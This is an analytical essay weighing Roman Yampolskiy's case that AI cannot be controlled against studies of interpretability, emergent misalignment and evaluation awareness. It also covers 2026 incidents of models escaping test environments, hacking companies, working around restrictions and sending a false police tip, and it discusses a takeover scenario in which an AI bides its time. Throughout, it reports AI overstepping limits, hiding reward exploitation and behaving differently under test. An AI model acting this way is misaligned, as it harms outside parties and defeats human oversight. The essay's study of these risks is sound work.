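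The 2024 episode discussed having AI explain AI as one way around the limits of human understanding. The best-known attempt at the time was *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), by Bills and colleagues at OpenAI. They had GPT-4 describe what each of the 307,200 neurons in the much older GPT-2 responds to, then predict each neuron's activity from the description alone. Just over 1,000 descriptions, about a third of one percent, scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

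Researchers have since learned to trace a model's calculations step by step. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. It computed the rough size of the sum and its last digit separately, then combined the two. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, its reply described carrying the one, the method taught in school, which did not match the steps they had traced. Their method gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

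Another Anthropic experiment tested whether such tools can uncover a bad motive. Marks and colleagues, in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that graded it and to keep quiet about doing so. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed.

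That is good evidence that neural networks are not hopelessly opaque. But Marks and colleagues had planted the motive themselves, so they could tell the teams whether they were right. With a system smarter than its testers, nobody would have the answer, and a team that found no hidden motive would not know whether one existed. Yampolskiy also worried in 2019 that an advanced AI could tailor false explanations to the person asking.

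Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This is the easiest explanation to read, but it is useful only if models do not tailor it. In an April 2026 experiment listed in METR's *Notes*, researchers trained four models to follow instructions about how to write their reasoning. On a different set of tasks, the models' average score for controlling their reasoning rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. The score was still low, but the increase took very little training. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that visible reasoning was becoming a less dependable way to oversee the most advanced models.

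### The monster and the mask

After pretraining, a model can continue a text in the voice of a physicist, a swindler or a frightened child. Developers then train it to answer as one helpful character. In the shoggoth picture, that character is the friendly mask, and the monster is whatever produces all the voices. The picture implies that the later training changes only the surface and that what lies underneath is alien.

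An accidental discovery supports the first idea. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. When they then asked it selected questions unrelated to code, about 20% of its answers were badly misaligned, and some recommended that AI enslave humanity. But good behaviour was as easy to restore as it was to remove. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI restored it in such models with a few hundred harmless examples. The character that appeared also wasn't very alien. It resembled a villain from human fiction, as one would expect of a machine that had learned from human writing.

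Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made the opposing case in *AI is easy to control* (2023). They argued that people manage to raise decent children and train dogs using only rewards, punishments and example, with no access to the brain. AI developers can read and change every number in a network, and their training method adjusts them all towards the behaviour they want. Belrose and Pope also thought that human values must be fairly simple, since nearly everyone in a society learns them, so a model would learn them before it became dangerous. They put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%. Adrià Garriga-Alonso defended a similar view in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025), arguing that models increasingly seem to want what their users want.

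Their argument deserves more weight than Yampolskiy gives it. Training shapes behaviour powerfully, as both experiments with GPT-4o's bad character showed. But being able to read every number in a network is far from understanding how it works. Training also rewards whatever the graders approve of, so graders who can't tell a good answer from a persuasive bad one will reward both. This is a small problem for recipes but becomes a large one when the model does physics that nobody else can follow.

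Yampolskiy said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that developers had not made any system safe even at its present level of ability, because people had got every language model to do things its makers did not intend. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because when a user talks a model into breaking its rules, the makers lose control to the user, not to the model.

Published assessments of 2026 models contain more relevant evidence. After Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests, Anthropic judged that they had pursued their tasks recklessly and ignored signs that the systems were real, but it found no attempt at concealment. This behavior looks more like a willingness to do anything to complete a task than like hidden hostility or reliably learned good values.

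The assessments are becoming harder to trust. In November 2026, METR's Notes reported on a comparison of 19 alignment tests with 36 tests of ability. Recent models could increasingly tell the two apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task obviously tempted them to misbehave. A model that detects a test may behave well for that reason alone. Good results still rule out the clumsier kinds of misbehaviour, but a more capable model would presumably be better at detecting the test.

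Anthropic's policy reflects this doubt. The constitution it published in January 2026 to guide the training of its Claude models asks Claude, for now, to put human oversight ahead of even its own ethical judgement, because training may have left Claude with mistaken beliefs or flawed values. Anthropic wrote that it would not need this rule if it were confident that Claude would defy people only when doing so was right, and that it was very far from having that confidence. Kaplan gave uncertainty about alignment as the reason for not letting AI improve itself without human supervision. This does not prove that alignment by default is false, but Anthropic has chosen not to rely on it despite having a strong commercial incentive to believe it.

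### Building AI that thinks like a person

If the trouble with AI is that it is alien, developers could try to make it more like humans. People have long practice in predicting other people and noticing when they lie. If a machine reasoned in human-sized steps, people could follow its reasoning, and it would probably fail in familiar ways. In 2023, the AI company Conjecture proposed this kind of approach, called "cognitive emulation". It hoped to build systems whose abilities people could predict and limit, without first solving alignment.

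Yampolskiy objects that humans are a poor model for a safe machine. "Most people are not safe", he told Perry in 2021. They behave well by the moral standards of their own time and place, but later generations may find that behaviour appalling. He told Fridman that psychopaths and members of doomsday cults are human too, and that some killers would have taken millions of lives if they'd had the weapons. He also argues that even a faithful copy of a decent person would have changing values, as his own have changed since he was six.

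A human-like machine might not explain itself well either. Yampolskiy's 2019 paper describes people as black boxes who cannot say how they recognise a face. In experiments, patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated confidently made up reasons for things they had just done, much as Claude gave a false account of how it did addition.

People live with these faults because no single person can do much. Everyone needs sleep and the cooperation of others, and everyone eventually dies. A machine with a human mind and human limits would be about as dangerous as one more person, and Yampolskiy's argument from the gap in intelligence would not apply to it. Researchers could also test it properly, because people of similar ability could check its work. But the test results would no longer be reliable once somebody ran it at a thousand times human speed or made a million copies,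 and a developer with competitors would have strong reasons to do both.

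## Accidents so far and how a catastrophe would unfold

Yampolskiy relies on the history of AI failures as well as on theorems and measurements. In the 2023 episode, Docker asks whether accidents will increase, which Yampolskiy had been predicting since 2016.

### A pattern in old failures

*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016; the second author's name is a joke) lists 16 failures of AI systems between 1959 and 2016. The first is the General Problem Solver, a program that could not solve real problems, and the last is a chatbot that became abusive on Twitter. Others include a factory robot that killed a man and a fatal self-driving car crash. Yampolskiy drew a general rule from these cases: "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X." He predicted that failures would become more frequent and more serious in proportion to AI's capabilities,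 and repeated the prediction in *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* (2019).

The 2016 paper describes the timeline as exponential, and ten of the 16 failures date from the last two years it covers. But Yampolskiy thanks his Facebook and Twitter contacts for supplying examples, and people on social media mostly remember recent news. The list doesn't show failures becoming more serious either. Its most dangerous entry is from 1983, when a warning system falsely reported a nuclear attack, while one of the 2016 entries is a Go program that lost a game.

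Yampolskiy said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that accidents are always proportionate to a system's capabilities. That is true of almost any machine, so it is little help in judging danger. Capability limits how much damage a system can do, but the damage it actually does also depends on how carefully people build and use it. Fridman offered aviation as a counterexample because he thought automation had greatly reduced crashes.

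### Counting incidents

The AI Incident Database collects reports of AI systems that caused harm or nearly did. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the database's totals as 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. According to RockCyber, the 2024 total was up 56.4% from about 149 in 2023. The 2025 total was up about another 55%. Going by the numbering in Atherton (2025), the database's editors added 101 entries in the three months to October 2025. They added 148 in the three months to July 2026. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers news reports automatically. It recorded a monthly peak of 435 incidents in January 2026.

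This is what Yampolskiy predicted about frequency, but the use of AI also grew quickly. ComplexDiscovery reports that by the time of the 2026 AI Index, 88% of organisations used AI, and generative AI had reached 53% of the population within three years. If a product's users and accidents both double, the product is as safe as before. In a survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, the share of businesses reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among the businesses that had incidents, however, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%.

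Reporting has changed as well. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Its automatic labels are also broad. It classed a forecast that AI would cost Germany 800,000 jobs over 15 years as a hazard, and 850 job cuts at the airline Qantas as an incident. The AI Incident Database relies on human editors, whose choices about where to search affect what it contains. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that many of the latest entries come from Kosovo because he decided to search its local press, and warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

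Most importantly, the database includes many incidents that Yampolskiy's prediction about accidents does not cover, because his timeline left out hacking and other deliberate harm. Of the 148 entries from May to July 2026, 64 are scams, political manipulation or synthetic sexual images. Only 29 concern physical systems such as robots and vehicles, or agents and cybersecurity, and some of those are criminal attacks. Yampolskiy did predict separately that malicious use would grow, but a rise in such misuse is poor evidence that people are losing control of machines.

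The data don't show whether accidents are getting more severe, because the total counts each incident as one, however serious it was. The same batch includes an agent that reportedly tried to delete a Meta researcher's emails despite orders to stop, and a deadly American strike on an Iranian school in which reports implicated an AI targeting system.

### Tests that reached real systems

The 2026 cases that bear most directly on control happened while companies were testing their models. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several models had broken out of an isolated test environment, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,000 records of its own security tests and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.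 It disclosed a fourth case in September. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the first search had missed it, and a wider search of 481 million records found no others.

Other developers had similar cases. Meta confirmed one, which CNN reported in August in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Google's models entered the systems of three companies, according to the Indian Express article *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

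Anthropic's four cases began with a human mistake. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them online. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. As is usual in these tests, the models also lacked the safeguards against hacking in Anthropic's released versions. But the models had evidence that the systems were real and discounted it, and Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned.

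In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Because the access was deliberate, a misconfiguration cannot explain what happened.

In October, Anthropic reported more unintended actions in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, this time on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. One model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal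 evaluations.

Yampolskiy told The Great Simplification that the OpenAI incident confirmed what he had published in 2012 about AI escaping confinement. He was more worried that, by his account, it had gone undetected for months. The later cases support him on both points, since they involved models from several leading developers and some were discovered only when the developer reviewed old records. They also support his argument that testing becomes dangerous once a model is capable enough, because a test of whether a model is safe can release it into the world. The human mistakes don't weaken his case much, since he argues that keeping control forever would require people never to make one.

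But the reported harm was small, and the developers could still investigate, disclose and correct what had happened. Anthropic also agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation. This fits Rohin Shah's expectation that small failures would come before fatal ones. Yampolskiy can reply that correction worked because the models did not resist it. He told Fridman that people could keep up "for a while", so successful corrections in 2026 do not contradict his forecast about much smarter AI.

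### Whether accidents make people careful

Small AI accidents help only if people respond to them, and Yampolskiy expects people to get used to them instead. He compares accidents to vaccines, which make the body slightly ill and prepare it to tolerate the disease. He told Fridman that if an AI accident kills 12 people, others will point out that smoking kills far more and that everyone else is still here, and research will continue. Fridman instead expected a dramatic demonstration of danger to alarm people and lead to regulation.

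Events in 2026 support both views. After an OpenAI agent breached an Australian health department website in June, Australia's prime minister announced an AI regulator with powers to set standards and impose penalties, according to the OECD monitor. Yampolskiy told Hagens that the US government had banned a few models and that at least two laboratories had paused their most advanced research for a couple of weeks. Yet in November Anthropic introduced the more capable Claude Fable 5.2. Developers became more careful in testing models but kept racing to build better ones, and Yampolskiy's vaccine argument is about that race.

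The 2023 episode also covers whether robots will make the risks of AI easier to notice. They do make some risks visible. The Chinese city of Zhuzhou suspended a robotaxi service after one of its cars hit two pedestrians, and a humanoid robot reportedly kicked a boy at a public demonstration in Xinjiang. When a car drives onto a pavement, the victims are obvious and a local authority can take the car off the road. But people who learn about AI from such accidents may worry about traffic safety rather than losing control of AI. The models that broke into companies did so without bodies, so no bystander could have seen it happen.

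### From tools to agents

In Digital Disruption's *Roman Yampolskiy*, an interview with Geoff Nielson, Yampolskiy described how he expects the danger to grow. While AI is a tool, its accidents usually have limited scope. A faulty medical program can harm its patients, but it can't harm everyone else.

Malicious people can do more damage with the same tools because they choose the target and keep trying. Yampolskiy's examples are a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus and a hacker who attacks nuclear power plants. He thinks such attacks could kill many people, though perhaps not everyone.

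The danger to all of humanity comes from agents that make their own decisions and are much smarter than people. Yampolskiy sees little difference between such a system destroying the planet by accident and doing it on purpose, since nobody could stop it or undo the damage. He suspects that a model would become superintelligent during training. He told Fridman that developers might train a model for nine months and it might become superintelligent after two, long before anyone tests it.

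The system might wait a decade before attacking, gathering resources and making backups while people gave it control of power grids, airlines and the economy because it ran them better. Fridman thought institutions would take decades to trust a machine that much. Yampolskiy answered that people adopt new technology quickly, and that the system could use hacking or manipulation to get whatever they did not hand over.

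The early steps are plausible, since people already use AI for fraud and cyberattacks, and agents have already crossed boundaries that their developers set. The final step is much harder, and a model that can break into a poorly protected company may still be unable to outwit every government, security team and rival AI at once, for years. The sudden jump in ability during training that Yampolskiy describes would leave no time to build defences. If abilities grow more gradually, developers could test a model during training and stop, but they would need tests that the model could not cheat.

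Yampolskiy distinguishes three outcomes. In the first, everyone dies. In the second, people suffer so badly that they wish they were dead, perhaps because a sadist controls the system or the system is curious about pain. Technology that extends life could make the suffering last much longer. In the third, people survive but lose their purpose, because machines do every job better. He calls this "ikigai risk", after a Japanese word for what makes life worth living. He is fairly cheerful about this outcome, comparing such people to retirees, who find things to do. He told Hagens that a world of free machine labour would be one of the best outcomes because people would still be alive.

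He also mentions a world in which people are safe and well fed but decide nothing, like animals in a zoo. This possibility weakens his estimate of extinction, because even a superintelligence that is certain to escape human control would not necessarily kill everyone. To show that it would, he needs a further argument about what it would want or what side effects its plans would have. Yampolskiy told Hagens only that, after it escaped control, it would be "a question of time before it decides to do something with us".

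### A forecast without a method

When Fridman asked how a superintelligence would kill everyone, Yampolskiy replied that Fridman was really asking how Yampolskiy would do it. He can list the standard possibilities, such as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, but his unpredictability argument leads him to expect that a much smarter system would find something new. Squirrels planning to kill humans would never think of the methods that humans could use against squirrels.

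Critics can object that a forecast with no mechanism can't be disproved. If someone shows that one route to extinction would fail, Yampolskiy can say that the machine would choose another. Fridman suggested that there are a limited number of ways to kill everyone and that people could prepare for them. Yampolskiy answered that defenders have to protect everything because an attacker needs to find only one weakness.

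Yampolskiy is right that people can predict an outcome without knowing how it will come about, as when a weak chess player expects to lose to a grandmaster. But the chess player's confidence comes from the results of many earlier games, and nobody has a record of how superintelligences behave. The forecast therefore depends on the argument that control is impossible and on the assumption that an uncontrolled machine would be deadly. It is reasonable for him not to say how a superintelligence would kill people, but this leaves critics with fewer steps to check, which is a reason to be less confident in the forecast.

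Some of his other claims are easier to test, such as his prediction that AI would escape confinement, which it did. His 2016 paper also contains the unfalsifiable rule that every security system will eventually fail: "If your security system has not failed, just wait longer."

### How risk adds up over a century

Fridman asked about the next hundred years, and Yampolskiy answered that developers would need to write the most complex software ever without a single bug and keep it that way for a century. But most bugs do not kill everyone, so the relevant quantity is the yearly chance of an irreversible disaster. If that chance stays at *r*, the chance of avoiding such a disaster for *n* years is (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

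| Yearly risk of disaster | Chance of surviving 100 years |
|---|---|
| 1% throughout | 37% |
| 6.7% throughout | 0.1% |
| 1% in the first decade, then halving every decade | 82% |
| 0.1% in the first decade, then doubling every decade | 0.0003% |

A 99.9% chance of disaster within a century requires a constant annual risk of about 6.7%, or one that starts lower and grows. In the table's last case, the annual risk starts at a tenth of the first case's, and humanity has a 73% chance of surviving the first fifty years but almost certainly dies out in the second fifty. In the third case, humanity would have about an 82% chance of surviving even over a period far longer than a century.

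The two sides largely agree about present systems. Yampolskiy allowed that developers might do a good job with the next few models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged that the company's models at the time posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. The two sides disagree about whether safety work can keep lowering the yearly risk as systems become more capable. In the 2026 incidents, more capable models created new dangers, and developers then removed some of those dangers.

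### The nines

Fridman introduced Yampolskiy as someone who puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity at "99.99 and many more nines percent". When Nielson asked about the figure, Yampolskiy said, "Keep adding nines." He said he keeps meeting people who expect doom for reasons independent of his own, and that each new reason adds another nine.

This works only if each reason is very likely to be fatal by itself. If two independent dangers each leave a 10% chance of survival, together they leave 1%, and a third such danger lowers that to 0.1%, so each one adds a nine. But a danger that leaves a 99% chance of survival barely changes the total. Most of the reasons also aren't independent, because they share the assumptions that somebody will build a superintelligence and that nobody can control it. If one of those assumptions is wrong, many of the nines disappear together.

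Yampolskiy told Nielson that he does not say 100% because one of his proofs might contain a mistake, or people might decide to build only narrow tools. The first reason alone makes 99.99% hard to defend. If there were a one in ten chance that his argument has a fatal flaw, and humanity had an even chance of surviving in that case, the risk could not exceed 95%. One in ten is a modest allowance, given the error rate that Yampolskiy cites for published mathematics.

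By September 2026 he had stopped treating the number as a measurement. He told Hagens that he uses "99%" to express his belief that a controlled superintelligence is impossible to build. This describes his view more accurately, but it means the number adds no evidence to the argument behind it.

Other experts give much lower figures. Fridman put the usual estimate among engineers who build advanced AI at 1% to 20%. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median answer for the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. They answered before the advances of the past three years, and they were estimating the overall danger from AI, whereas Yampolskiy's figure assumes that somebody builds a superintelligence. That difference explains the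 whole gap only if they thought a superintelligence very unlikely. Yampolskiy would also discount most of their answers because most of them do not work on safety. Their estimates are judgments, like his, but they show that his near-certainty is far from the usual view in the field.

### How much risk to accept

A risk of catastrophe far below 99.9% would still justify caution. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, not counting people who would have been born later. No regulator would approve an ordinary product with that risk.

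Yampolskiy asked Fridman whether people would have allowed cars if the inventor had announced that they would kill 100,000 Americans a year. Fridman put the real number at 30,000 to 40,000 and thought most people would accept it in return for the benefits. People can count road deaths, improve the cars and change the law, but Yampolskiy objects that nobody can weigh trillions of dollars in new wealth against an unknown number of deaths. He also objects that building superintelligence would be an experiment on eight billion people who cannot give informed consent, because nobody understands what they would be consenting to.

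The consent argument is too broad on its own, because it would also rule out burning coal and building nuclear weapons, which the whole world never consented to either. It is stronger when a mistake could kill everyone and nobody can opt out. Delay would also do harm, because people will die of diseases that a superintelligence might have cured. Yampolskiy answers that narrow tools could provide most of the benefits, including cures for cancer and ageing. If he is right, there is little reason to accept even a 1% risk. If only a general system could find those cures, the choice is harder, although people could still build one later if they waited.

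The 2023 interview also covers whether anyone will ever know who was right about AI. People could learn a good deal before any catastrophe. If safety work is succeeding, developers should discover breaches sooner and the harm per use should fall as models improve, whereas if Yampolskiy is right, breaches should become more serious and harder to detect. But a long quiet period would not prove him wrong, because he thinks a superintelligence might bide its time. Nobody would find out who was right if it then killed everyone, or if governments adopted the permanent ban he wants.
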